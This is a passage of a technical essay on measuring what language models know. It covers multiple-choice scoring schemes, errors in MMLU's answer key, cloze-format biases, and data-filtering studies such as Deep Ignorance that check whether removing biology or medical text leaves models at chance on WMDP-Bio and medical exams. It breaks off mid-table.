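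In the cloze format, a score below chance suggests that the wrong options in a subject are more familiar to the model than the right ones. Evaluators should therefore publish negative values, at least for single subjects.

### Scoring schemes from education

Teachers have long used other ways to award points on multiple-choice tests. In *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), researchers from the University of Maryland and two other universities tried six of them on 31 models, using 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The models received instructions and wrote their answers. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the models' ranking under each scheme and their ranking by ordinary accuracy on ARC. Rewording the ordinary instructions gave a correlation of 0.93.

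| Scheme | What the model does | Points with four options | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative marking | Chooses an option or abstains | 1 if right, −1/3 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0.94 |
| Confidence-based marking | Chooses an option and gives its confidence | Low: 1 or 0; medium: 2 or −2; high: 3 or −6 | 0.95 |
| Elimination | Lists the options it considers wrong | Share of wrong options listed, or 0 if it lists the right one | 0.80 |
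| Elimination with negative marking | Lists the options it considers wrong | 1/3 for each wrong option listed, −1 for the right one | 0.80 |
| Personal point allocation | Gives each option a probability | More for a higher probability on the right option | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | Tries again after each mistake | 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0 for success on the first to fourth try | 0.86 |

Negative marking is the same as rescaling for chance when a model never abstains. With accuracy s and n options, the score is s − (1 − s)/(n − 1), which simplifies to (s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n). Unsurprisingly, then, negative marking changed the ranking no more than new wording did.

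The paper concludes that elimination, point allocation and repeated answering test abilities that accuracy misses. Some of the change in ranking probably has simpler causes. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.4% under ordinary scoring and 0.2% under point allocation. Even a model that gave all four options the same probability should score higher than that, so the scoring program probably couldn't read most of its answers. GLM-4.6 dropped similarly on ARC, from 96.6% to 48.3%. Scores at the top of the ARC ranking are also very close, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 one question apart, and the results come from a single run.

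Base models can't reliably follow such instructions, but an evaluator can apply two of the schemes directly to likelihoods. For answer until correct, the evaluator sorts the options by score and gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0 points depending on whether the right one ranks first, second, third or last. Guessing would earn 50% on average. Sorting uses no extra input tokens, whereas the written version on SuperGPQA used a median of 45,695 per question, compared with 1,602 for ordinary scoring. It would also distinguish a subject in which the right answer usually comes second from one in which it usually comes last, although accuracy is zero in both cases. For point allocation, the evaluator can use each option's share of the options' total probability as the model's probability for that option. *Check The Scoreboard* did not test either variant, so their effect on rankings of base models is unknown.

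### Errors in MMLU's answer key

Errors in the answer key make an average score less reliable. Gema and colleagues did the manual review that found so many errors in virology. Fourteen people checked 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, looking up the original source where they could find it. The table shows the seven subjects with the most faulty questions.

| Subject | Faulty, of 100 | Wrong answer in the key | Several right answers | No right answer | Unclear question or options |
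|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| College chemistry | 25 | 21 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Professional law | 18 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| Human sexuality | 17 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Business ethics | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Formal logic | 13 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

Nine other subjects, including philosophy and medical genetics, had no identified errors. Elsewhere, the errors have various causes. Some chemistry questions ran over several lines in the original, so part of the question became option A and option D was lost. Law questions often don't specify a jurisdiction. One econometrics question refers to an equation that is missing.

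The estimated error rate for the whole test depends on the choice of mean. Gema and colleagues weight the subjects by size and get 6.5%, while the plain average of the 57 subjects' error rates is 5.9%. Professional law accounts for most of the difference, since its 1,534 questions contain about 30% of all the estimated errors. Law's error rate of 18% comes from a sample of 100 questions, so it has a standard error of almost 4 points. The virology figure is also somewhat uncertain, because the three annotators agreed less on virology (Cohen's kappa 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on formal logic (0.96).

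A wrong key lowers the highest score that a model can reach and makes differences between models look smaller. Suppose that a model knows the true answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, and that a share w of the questions has a wrong answer in the key. The model gets no points for knowing the answers to those questions, so its accuracy is:

accuracy = k(1 − w) + (1 − k)/4 = 0.25 + k(0.75 − w)

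With a perfect key, accuracy runs from 25% to 100%. With w = 0.33, as in virology, it runs from 25% to 67%. A model that improves from knowing half of the subject to knowing 80% would gain 22.5 points with a perfect key but only 12.6 with this one. Anyone who uses the virology score to check whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge will therefore underestimate the difference between models. Unclear questions make the measurement even worse.

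Actual scores fit this pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both rose from 60% on all the virology questions to 91% on the sound ones. The changes in ranking that Gema and colleagues also emphasise, such as Llama 3.1 405B moving from 16th place to first, are weak evidence. Only 43 virology questions in the sample were sound, and the ten models compared got between 37 and 40 of them right, so a single question separates first place from fifth. The old ranks also came from a longer list of models than the new ranks did.

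The answer key can't explain one of their examples. They report that GPT-4 scored 91% on all the human sexuality questions and 43% on the sound ones. A score of 91% on the subject's 131 questions means about 12 mistakes, but 43% on the 83 sound questions means about 47. The two figures must come from different sets of answers or contain an error.

In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the answer key. But most of the faulty questions in these subjects have several right answers, and a model that knows the subject can match the key by choosing one of them.

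### Differences between subjects in the cloze format

Even if the answer key has no errors, cloze scoring makes it hard to compare a model's accuracy in two subjects, because the form of the answers changes with the subject. In MMLU, a high school mathematics question may offer four numbers, such as 75, 76, 22 and 23, while a law question may have much longer options, such as one that begins "Yes, unless Hermit, when he planted the charge, intended only to deter". Correcting for length hardly matters for the numbers, but it may change which law option scores highest.

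The options can also be worded so similarly that the model has little to distinguish them by. In one professional medicine question, three of the four options begin with "Branch of the" and differ only in the name of a blood vessel. Under the raw sum, the shared words cancel out. Under a per-character mean, each option's score also depends on the length of the vessel's name.

Such differences also appear in *GreekMMLU* (2026), a set of 21,805 questions in Greek. Its questions and answers generally get longer at higher levels of education. Science questions tend to be short and full of formulas, while social science questions are longer because they often describe a situation. A scoring rule that favors short or long answers could therefore make a model look better at one level or in one field.

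Some subjects also have more questions that can't be answered without seeing the options. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, gives this example from MMLU: "Which of the following is true for Br2 at standard temperature and pressure?" The options describe bromine's color and state, but the cloze format doesn't show them, so the model can't tell which properties the question is about.

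Subjects also differ in how much calculation they require. Nine of GPT-3's ten weakest subjects were STEM subjects that rely on mathematics or calculation, and Hendrycks and colleagues showed that the model could recite the rule for the order of operations without applying it reliably. They used lettered options, but the cloze format doesn't let a model write out its working either. A low score in elementary mathematics can therefore mean something different from a low score in nutrition.

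Comparing two models on the same subject avoids most of these problems, because both are scored on the same answers under the same rule. To compare two subjects for one model, an evaluator can rescale each score using the model's no-question accuracy as the baseline instead of 25%. In a subject with 100 questions, both accuracies are noisy, so the rescaled score needs a wider error bar than the original accuracy.

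## Tests on models trained without a domain

Most experiments on scoring vary the test and use the same model. Researchers can also give the same test to two models trained in the same way, except that the training data for one leaves out the text on one subject. A good measure of knowledge should give that model a low score on the subject and roughly the same scores as the other model on everything else.

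Suppose the withheld subject is beekeeping, and a developer trains a pair of large models and a pair of small ones. The table gives invented accuracies, in percent, on four-option questions.

| Model | Beekeeping | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Large, trained on everything | 46 | 48 |
| Large, no beekeeping text | 25 | 47 |
| Small, trained on everything | 26 | 31 |
| Small, no beekeeping text | 25 | 31 |

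The large model trained on beekeeping text scores above chance on the beekeeping questions, and the large model trained without it scores at chance. Both small models score at chance, so the test doesn't detect the missing text. The small model trained on beekeeping text also gets the same result as the large model trained without it. A chance-level score is therefore evidence that a domain was left out of training only if an otherwise identical model trained with that domain scores clearly higher.

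Such pairs are rare because each model must be trained from scratch. The pretraining runs for the project described next used a computing contract worth $476,000.

### Models trained without text on dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to know whether developers can keep a model from learning about biological weapons by removing the relevant text from its training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and changed only the data:

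1. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms and flagged those that contained at least two.
2. For the "strong filter" model, the researchers deleted all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a shorter final stage.
3. For the "weak filter" model, they did the same in the main stage. In the final stage, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents, and the researchers deleted only the 5% of documents that it judged to be on the target topics.
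4. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models reread a little of their data to reach that total.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the project, says all other training settings were identical, so any difference in scores can be attributed to the data.

The researchers know which documents they removed, but not exactly which facts. On labeled documents, the term list caught 98% of the papers on the target topics, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A fact could also reach a filtered model through a document that contained only one of the terms.

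The test was WMDP-Bio, whose 1,273 questions cover subjects close to dangerous research without being dangerous themselves. It matched the filter very closely, because the filter's term list came from papers that its creators had collected, including the ones they used to write the questions. A measure that missed the difference under these conditions would be poor, but one that detects it might still miss a gap that matches the test less closely.

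Filtering the training data had little effect on the models' general knowledge. The unfiltered model scored 44.9% on MMLU, the strong filter model 43.2% and the weak filter model 44.8%. On HellaSwag, all three scored within 0.2 points of each other.

### The guessable questions

WMDP-Bio has serious shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, not far below the unfiltered model's 53%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore gave three larger open models the answer choices without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models got right, leaving a "robust" set of 868. The table gives percentage accuracy in the lettered format.

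| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79 | 39.91 | 41.16 |
| The 405 guessable ones | 73.33 | 49.14 | 56.79 |
| The other 868 | 43.20 | 34.68 | 33.87 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model's score on the 868 questions is 42.97% or 43.55%, so differences of less than a point mean little.)

The filtered models score about 40% on the full test, but much of that comes from the guessable questions. They answer about half of these correctly despite being trained on very little text about the subject, so the full score is weaker evidence of knowledge than it would normally be.

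Shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, though. Filtering lowered accuracy by 24 and 17 points on the 405 guessable questions, but by only about 9 on the others. A filtered model can pick the longest answer as easily as an unfiltered one, so if the guessable questions tested only such tricks, both should have scored nearly the same. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger found that a model can use its knowledge to infer a missing question from the options, and the same probably happened here. Deleting these questions therefore removes some evidence of knowledge along with the shortcuts.

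The 868 remaining questions also contain shortcuts. Llama 3.3 chose the right option without seeing the question 696 times in total, and 291 of those answers were on the 868, an accuracy of 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2. The filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%, close to what Llama 3.3, a much larger model, gets from the options alone. Their nine or ten points above chance may come from general knowledge of biology or from clues in the options, so they don't show that the models learned the withheld material.

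### The cloze version

O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find questions that make no sense without the list of options, and removed these 197 to create a cloze version with 1,076 questions. The prompt begins with "Complete the following biology questions with the correct answer", followed by the question and "Answer:". The researchers normalised the scores by length.

The description tells the model that the subject is biology, so this test differs slightly from one that gives only the question. The filtered and unfiltered models both received the same description, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

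The unfiltered model scored 36.34%, about 11 points above chance. The strong filter model scored 24.44% and the weak filter model 26.77%. Two models that used other combinations of the same filters scored 25.74% and 25.19%. With 1,076 questions, the standard error at chance level is about 1.3 points, so none of the four filtered models did detectably better than guessing.

One way to compare the formats is to calculate how much of the model's advantage over guessing disappeared. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used this method when they removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a model at Anthropic:

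share kept = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

Their model's accuracy on WMDP questions, with demonstrations in the prompt, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Its margin above the 25% expected from guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which they report as a 33% reduction. They give both accuracies as ±0.4. If these are standard errors of independent measurements, the reduction has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

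The next table applies the formula to the Deep Ignorance models.

| Test | Advantage lost, strong filter | Advantage lost, weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered, 405 guessable questions | 50% | 34% |
| Lettered, 868 other questions | 47% | 51% |
| Cloze, 1,076 questions | 105% | 84% |

The 105% means that the model scored slightly below chance, which luck easily explains. The lettered test suggests that the filters removed about half of the model's knowledge of the subject, while the cloze test suggests that they removed nearly all of it. The cloze result is more believable because the researchers deleted almost all the relevant text.

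However, cloze scores were low even for models trained on unfiltered biology text. O'Brien and colleagues tested six other open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which scored 61–72% on the full lettered test but only 36–50% in the cloze format. Google's Gemma-3 4B beat the unfiltered model by nine points on the 868 lettered questions but tied with it in the cloze format, at 36%. The cloze format is therefore good for detecting missing knowledge, but less useful for comparing two models that both have some.

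### Two rankings of the same safeguards

O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a pretrained model to scramble its internal activations when the text concerns a chosen topic. In the lettered format, the models with circuit breaking scored slightly lower than the filtered models, so circuit breaking appeared to be the better safeguard. But the filtered models scored slightly lower in the cloze format.

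A likely reason is that the two methods damage different abilities. Filtering removes facts, but the model can still read a list of options and use any clues in it, which raises its score in the lettered format. Circuit breaking also disrupts the model's reading of the options, because they are about the forbidden topic. The cloze format doesn't show the list, so filtered models lose this advantage.

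An open-book test supports this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered them with and without the abstract in the prompt. According to EleutherAI, the filtered models were nearly at chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. The filtered models could read the material and handle the question format, so they did badly without the abstract because they lacked the facts. The models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract.

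A low score can therefore have different causes. A filtered model scores low mostly because it never learned the facts. A model with circuit breaking may still have the facts in its weights, with the safeguard keeping it from using them. Neither format alone would distinguish these causes.

### A control for exam practice

Filtering could also lower a model's score on lettered multiple-choice questions by reducing its practice with the format. If the deleted documents included many exam-style questions, the filtered models would have scored lower even if they knew as much as the unfiltered ones.

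To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered and weak filter models extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training material. They first ran the term filter over these documents so that the extra training would not teach the withheld subject. The table gives percent accuracy on the 868 questions.

| Model | Before practice | After practice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
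| Unfiltered | 43.55 | 45.62 | 2.07 |
| Weak filter | 33.87 | 35.83 | 1.96 |
| Gap | 9.68 | 9.79 | |

Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the filtered model's lower score most likely comes from "genuine ignorance". The result supports this, since a model held back by lack of practice should have gained more than the other model. The gains were small because both models had already seen plenty of similar material in the final training stage, which contained 8.4 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of instructions and exercises that includes many multiple-choice questions.

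### Models trained without medical text

The main limitation O'Brien and colleagues name in the 2026 conference version of their paper is that they studied one set of models with one kind of test, multiple-choice questions. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used several kinds of test on smaller models. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology and other subjects.

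They trained models of several sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web pages. At each size, one model read everything and three had some form of filter:

- **Document filtering** deletes every page that a classifier labels as medical.
- **Loss masking** leaves medical tokens on the page but doesn't train the model to predict them.
- **Token removal** also replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

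They then compared the models on four measures.

| Measure | Procedure | Result for the filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on medical text | Average the negative log-probability of each token in medical research articles | Much worse than the ordinary model, especially after token removal |
| Cloze accuracy | Test the base models without further training | Around chance on medical questions, close to the ordinary model on others |
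| Lettered accuracy | Train the 1.8-billion models on the exam format, then score the answer letter | Near chance on two sets of medical exam questions |
| Graded free answers | Train the 1.8-billion models to chat, then have Claude Sonnet 4 grade their answers to common health questions | Far fewer correct answers after token filtering, a smaller drop after document filtering |

Loss is closely related to the likelihood score because both come from token probabilities. Measuring it requires no questions, wrong options or training on a format, so the researchers could use it for every model size. To make the differences easier to interpret, they estimated how much computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. The estimate was about 1/7,000 of the computing that the filtered model had used for the largest model with token removal, and about 1/30 for document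 filtering.

To measure lettered accuracy, the researchers first had to train the models on the format. They used 122,000 questions from nine sets, none of them a medical exam. Almost three-quarters came from RACE, which tests reading. On held-out questions of the same kinds, accuracy rose from 0.23 to 0.66. Before this training, the lettered format would have produced scores near chance on every subject, including those covered in the models' training data. The gain was two points in Deep Ignorance and 43 points here, so an evaluator can't assume how much format training a model needs.

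On MedMCQA and on a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, all the filtered models scored near chance after the format training. Token filtering slightly lowered the models' accuracy on MMLU's biology questions but did not noticeably lower it on other subjects.

The graded answers give more detail about what the models lack than a multiple-choice test, which would record only whether each answer was right. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the ordinary model described symptoms such as a sore throat and a runny nose. All three filtered models wrote about low temperatures, apparently taking "cold" to mean the weather. The size of the drop in correct answers is less certain, because Rathi and Radford write that token filtering made them ten times rarer, but the caption to their chart gives a figure of up to 20 times.

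### What agreement between the measures adds

Each of the four measures depends on something besides medical knowledge. The wording of an option affects cloze accuracy, lettered accuracy depends on the model's skill at answering by letter, and a free answer can lose marks because the model writes badly. Loss also depends on how familiar the model is with the style of research articles. When all four get worse on medicine and the accuracy scores stay about the same on unrelated subjects, missing medical knowledge is the simplest explanation.

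The cloze result matters most for likelihood testing because it shows broadly the same pattern as the methods that needed extra training or a grader. Together with the cloze scores from Deep Ignorance, it is good evidence that a cloze test detects when a whole subject was left out of a model's training.

The measures show effects in the same direction but of different sizes. Token removal was more than 200 times as effective as document filtering by the compute-based estimate, but both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on MedMCQA. Once accuracy is at chance, removing more knowledge of the subject can't lower it, so a developer choosing between two strong filters needs to look at loss or free-form answers as well as accuracy.

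The measures are also less independent than they look. Loss masking changes which tokens count towards the loss in training, so a high loss on medical text is partly a direct result of the method, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge. They also based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in the three medical tests they later used. All four measures depend on medical vocabulary, and a model that has hardly ever had to predict "thrombus" will do badly on any option, article or answer that needs it. The agreement between the measures shows that the models lack knowledge of medicine as a whole, but not that a cloze test could detect a few missing facts in a model that has learned the rest of medicine.

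### Chance-level scores and small models

Rathi and Radford used their exam-style and free-answer tests only on the largest models, after finding that smaller ones were too weak, even unfiltered, to show whether filtering had any effect. Their first 1.8-billion-parameter models, trained on ordinary web pages, also did poorly, so they switched to educational pages. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it scored above 50% on WMDP-Bio, which left room for a filtered model to do worse.

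Models that are too weak for a test will score about 25%, which is chance, with or without the filter, as the small beekeeping pair did. If there is no matching model trained without the filter, an evaluator can at least test the same model on other subjects of similar difficulty. If it also scores at chance on those, its score on the withheld subject is not evidence about the filter's effect.

A score at chance also doesn't prove that a model knows nothing. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, each additional 1% of questions it knows adds 0.75 percentage points to its accuracy. For the weak filter model's cloze score of 26.77%, the 95% confidence interval extends up to about 29.4%, so the model could know the answers to as many as 6% of the questions. For the strong filter model, the limit is about 3%. By the same calculation, the unfiltered model knew about 15%, so the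 filters clearly had a large effect.

Tests without answer options avoid the 25% floor, because a model has almost no chance of producing the right word by luck. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with models trained on anonymised text, which is meant to stop them from memorising facts. On the LAMA facts, the ordinary model in the smallest pair, with 135 million parameters, scored 12.5% and its anonymised counterpart scored 0.7%. For the largest pair, with 3 billion parameters, the scores were 40.3% and 3.8%. The test clearly separated the smallest pair even though the ordinary model knew only a small part of the material. This may be partly because LAMA asks about simpler facts than a medical exam does.

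### Checking a measure on many models

Deep Ignorance compares all its filtered models with a single unfiltered one, so it can't show how much scores would vary between training runs. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested measures on 60 models. The domain was a set of authors invented for a benchmark called TOFU, so no model could have learned about them anywhere else.

1. Train 30 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on material that includes the facts about certain invented authors, presented in different ways, such as biographies or questions and answers.
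2. Train 30 other versions on similar material without those facts.
3. Score all 60 models with the measure being tested.
4. Compute the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. A perfect measure has an AUC of 1, and a useless one 0.5.

They applied this procedure to 12 measures. ROUGE, which counts how many words a written answer shares with the correct one, had an AUC of 0.79. If an evaluator compared a model trained on the domain with one trained without it, ROUGE would give the second model the higher score about one time in five. One reason is that an answer can share ordinary words with the correct one and still get the fact wrong.

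*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) uses the same design to compare 20 measures. The paper's new measure, which examines the model's internal activations instead of its answers, did best. According to the paper, a score can fall even when a model has lost no knowledge. For example, storing a model's weights with less numerical precision can make it write worse answers, which lowers its ROUGE score.

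The same procedure would work for cloze accuracy on exam questions, but it would require dozens of models, some trained with a real subject and some without it. Fine-tuning a small model on invented authors takes far less compute. But the model learns those facts from a small, concentrated set of examples, whereas it learns medicine from mentions scattered across billions of tokens. A measure that works well on the invented authors may therefore work less well on a subject learned in pretraining.

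## Comparisons with other measures of what a model knows

Researchers can test what a model knows by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, asking it to write an answer, or training a small program to judge answers from its internal activations. These methods tend to give similar results for a model that has read almost nothing about a subject such as medicine, because it does badly on all of them. For a model that has learned part of a subject, the results agree less, and it can seem to know much more under one method than under another.

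### The debate over prompting in 2023

Early comparisons used tests of grammar. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared two kinds of test. A direct test gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. A prompted test puts the same words inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. To pass the prompted test, a model must know the grammar and also be able to report its own prediction.

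Four experiments compared the two methods on six models, three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. The tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two endings (for example, whether an archer releases an arrow or an interview), judging whether a sentence is good English, and picking the better of two sentences. The direct method nearly always did best. The further a task was from predicting the next word, the less the two methods agreed.

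Hu and Levy conclude that a model may have learned a grammatical rule even if it fails a prompt about it. They borrow the linguistic distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. For a language model, competence would be the information in its string probabilities, and performance would be its response to a prompt. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that a model's errors directly reflect its competence, because a model, unlike a person, can't use extra time to correct a mistake.

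Their evidence only partly applies to testing subject knowledge, because they used no demonstrations or chat models and tested knowledge of English, not of facts. The direct method also had an advantage on the first task, because the prompts asked the model to report its next-word probabilities, which the direct method measures.

*My Answer is C* (2024) found that the most probable letter at the start of a model's reply can differ from the answer the reply gives, even on ordinary exam questions with lettered options. For Llama2-7b-Chat on MMLU, the two differed on 51.4% of the questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by letter probability and 41.0% by written answer. The prompt's layout caused some of the disagreement. In one test, when the prompt showed the answer format as "Answer: C", the letter probabilities favored C about 85% of the time, while the written answers were more evenly spread.

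Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared ways of extracting a model's choice with human readers' judgments, using eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Traditional methods often underestimated the models, and methods that used another language model to find the answer overestimated them. Strict instructions about the answer format made extraction easier but left the models less room to reason. The only probabilities in the comparison were those of answer letters, so it gives little evidence about the cloze format.

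### Accuracy and model size

The largest comparison of likelihood ranking and prompting is by Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*. They tested 95 open models (45 base and 50 instruction-tuned) from 15 families, with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. The 88,910 questions came from ten sets, including ARC, OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro.

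1. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, turned each answer option into a full statement. For a question about what clouds form, each statement would begin "The type of water formation formed by clouds is".
2. In the ranking test, each model scored every statement separately, without seeing the question or the other options. The statement with the lowest perplexity counted as its choice. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so the lowest perplexity is the highest per-token mean over the whole statement.
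3. In the prompted test, each model saw the question with its lettered options and had to write only the letter.

Ranking accuracy rose slowly with model size and levelled off well below the best prompted scores. Instruction tuning hardly changed it. Prompted accuracy rose steeply, by a roughly constant amount for each doubling in size. Prompting often gave much lower accuracy than ranking in small models and much higher accuracy in large ones. It overtook ranking at a much smaller size in instruction-tuned models than in base models. Prompting overtook ranking only in larger models on SciQ, a set of science questions, than on OpenBookQA, because ranking accuracy on SciQ was already 65–85%.

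To explain the difference, Bondielli and colleagues propose that ranking measures preferences a model acquires in pretraining, which improve only gradually with size. They think instruction tuning mostly teaches the model to turn weak preferences into a definite choice. On this account, much of the gain in prompted accuracy comes from better answering rather than more knowledge. They also allow that picking from a visible list may be an easier task.

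Their control experiment supports the second explanation at least as well as the first. On 51 of the models, they scored each option's text as a continuation of a prompt that contained the question and all the options. This is also a likelihood test, but its accuracy rose with size much as prompted accuracy did. The important difference therefore seems to be whether the model sees the options, and not whether a program reads probabilities or a written letter. (The test for a difference between the two slopes gave p = 0.58, which doesn't prove that they are equal.)

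The study did not include the bare-question cloze test. That test probably behaves more like statement ranking, since Gu and colleagues found that weak and strong models differ much less in the cloze format than in the lettered one.

The scoring rule may also explain part of the slow growth. Perplexity averages over the whole statement, including the words that all the options share, and those words can change which option scores best. Suppose the insulin options from earlier become statements with the ten-token opening "The place in the body where insulin is made is", and the answers keep their invented log-likelihoods of −3.0, −6.0 and −8.8 over one, five and eight tokens. The table gives the per-token mean for three possible log-likelihoods of the shared opening.

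| Log-likelihood of the opening | Liver | Beta cells of the pancreas | The front lobe of the pituitary gland | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.727 | −0.733 | −0.767 | Liver |
| −7 | −0.909 | −0.867 | −0.878 | Beta cells |
| −20 | −2.091 | −1.733 | −1.600 | Pituitary |

The answers are equally probable in all three rows, but the model's choice is different each time. Extra tokens tend to lower the average log-probability after a predictable opening, which favors short answers, and raise it after a surprising one, which favors long answers. If the log-probabilities were summed instead, the shared words would add the same amount to every answer's score and would not affect the choice. Bondielli and colleagues found that the perplexity of correct statements tended to fall as models grew, so the length bias from averaging probably changes with model size too.

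They also found that a model's first and second choices usually had almost the same perplexity, which they took as a sign of weak preferences. But averaging over many shared words makes small gaps likely. In the middle row, the top two statements have perplexities of 2.38 and 2.41, although the beta cells answer is 16 times as probable as the pituitary one.

### Probes that start from a database of facts

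Exam questions vary in form, so they are hard to convert into comparable statements. A database of facts avoids this problem because one sentence pattern can serve hundreds of facts. *LM-Pub-Quiz* (Ploner, Wiland and colleagues, 2024) presents a testing program based on BEAR, a set of 7,731 facts in 60 relations from the database Wikidata. For the capital of Uganda, the program compares a sentence naming Kampala with versions that name Thimphu, Buenos Aires or another capital instead. Each answer in a relation is correct equally often, so a model gains nothing by always choosing a famous one. The program scores the whole sentence, so the answer can stand anywhere in it. It also works with masked models such as BERT, which learn to fill gaps in a text instead of predicting the next word.

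The program also reports scores by domain. Further training on scientific abstracts raised GPT-2's score on science facts, so the method can detect learning in one field.

In another experiment, the researchers trained BERT further on abstracts from ten scientific fields and measured how much general knowledge it lost. They tested the same facts in two ways, first by having the model fill a blank with any token from its vocabulary of about 30,000, and then by having it rank a fixed list of answers. The fill-in test showed a much larger loss. For a sentence about Marie Curie's native language, the retrained model's top three words were "considered", "discussed" and "presented". The model had adapted to the style of abstracts, but its ranking of possible answers had changed far less.

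Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, dropped the sentence pattern as well. To ask for Einstein's year of birth, they give the model a list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and check whether 1879 is the most probable continuation. The examples have to convey both the question and the form of the answer, so the method uses about 50.

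Words are left out because a prompt can give away part of the answer. In earlier work on the positions people held, a prompt with "is elected" scored higher than one with "has the position of". "Elected" rules out jobs such as professor, so the higher score may not reflect more knowledge.

Wu and colleagues compared their lists with sentence patterns on 12 relations and four open models. The ranking test compared the right answer with 99 others of the same type, so the chance level was 1%.

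| Prompt | Model writes the right answer | Model ranks the right answer first of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns found by a program | 32% | 50% |
| Patterns written by people | 45% | 71% |
| List of examples | 61% | 78% |

With every prompt, the model scored 17 to 26 points higher when it ranked answers than when it wrote them. The lists of examples helped most when the model had to write the answer, probably because they also show what an answer looks like. The lists still worked when they included examples about invented people, but wrong birth years lowered the probability of correct answers nearby.

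Wu and colleagues then tested 49 models on 20,000 facts. Instruction-tuned models nearly always scored lower than their base versions, which they interpret as a reduction in extractable knowledge. The lower scores could also mean that chat training makes a model worse at continuing a bare list.

Another of their findings is doubtful. They report that large models often miss facts that smaller models from the same family get right. By their figures, the largest Pythia model knew only 40% of the facts the smallest one knew, although it answered 65% of all the questions correctly. If so, it did worse on the facts the smallest model knew than on the others. The same odd pattern holds in all six families they compared, so they may have divided by the number of facts the larger model knew instead of the number the smaller one knew.

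### Inside-Out: outward scores and a trained probe

All these methods judge a model by its output probabilities or its written answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models hold more knowledge than their outputs reveal. This required a definition of knowledge that applies to both. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one:

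K = number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / number of pairs

A model has full knowledge of a question if K is 1. The full definition averages K over all wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one. With four options and one correct answer, K is 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0, the same points that the "answer until correct" scheme awards. K depends on the scoring method, so the same model can have different amounts of knowledge under different methods.

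The experiment had four steps.

1. The researchers selected about 1,700 questions that are hard to guess, about people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and the authors of books.
2. Three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each wrote 1,000 answers to every question, and another model marked them. The researchers added the correct answer from their dataset if it was missing.
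3. They scored every answer in three outward ways. Two were the answer's probability and its per-token version. The third, P(True), shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the reply that means "correct".
4. They also scored every answer with a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the answer is correct.

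The table shows Gemma 2 9B's scores for a question about which company makes the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes this bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" both count as correct.

| Answer | Probability | Per token | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
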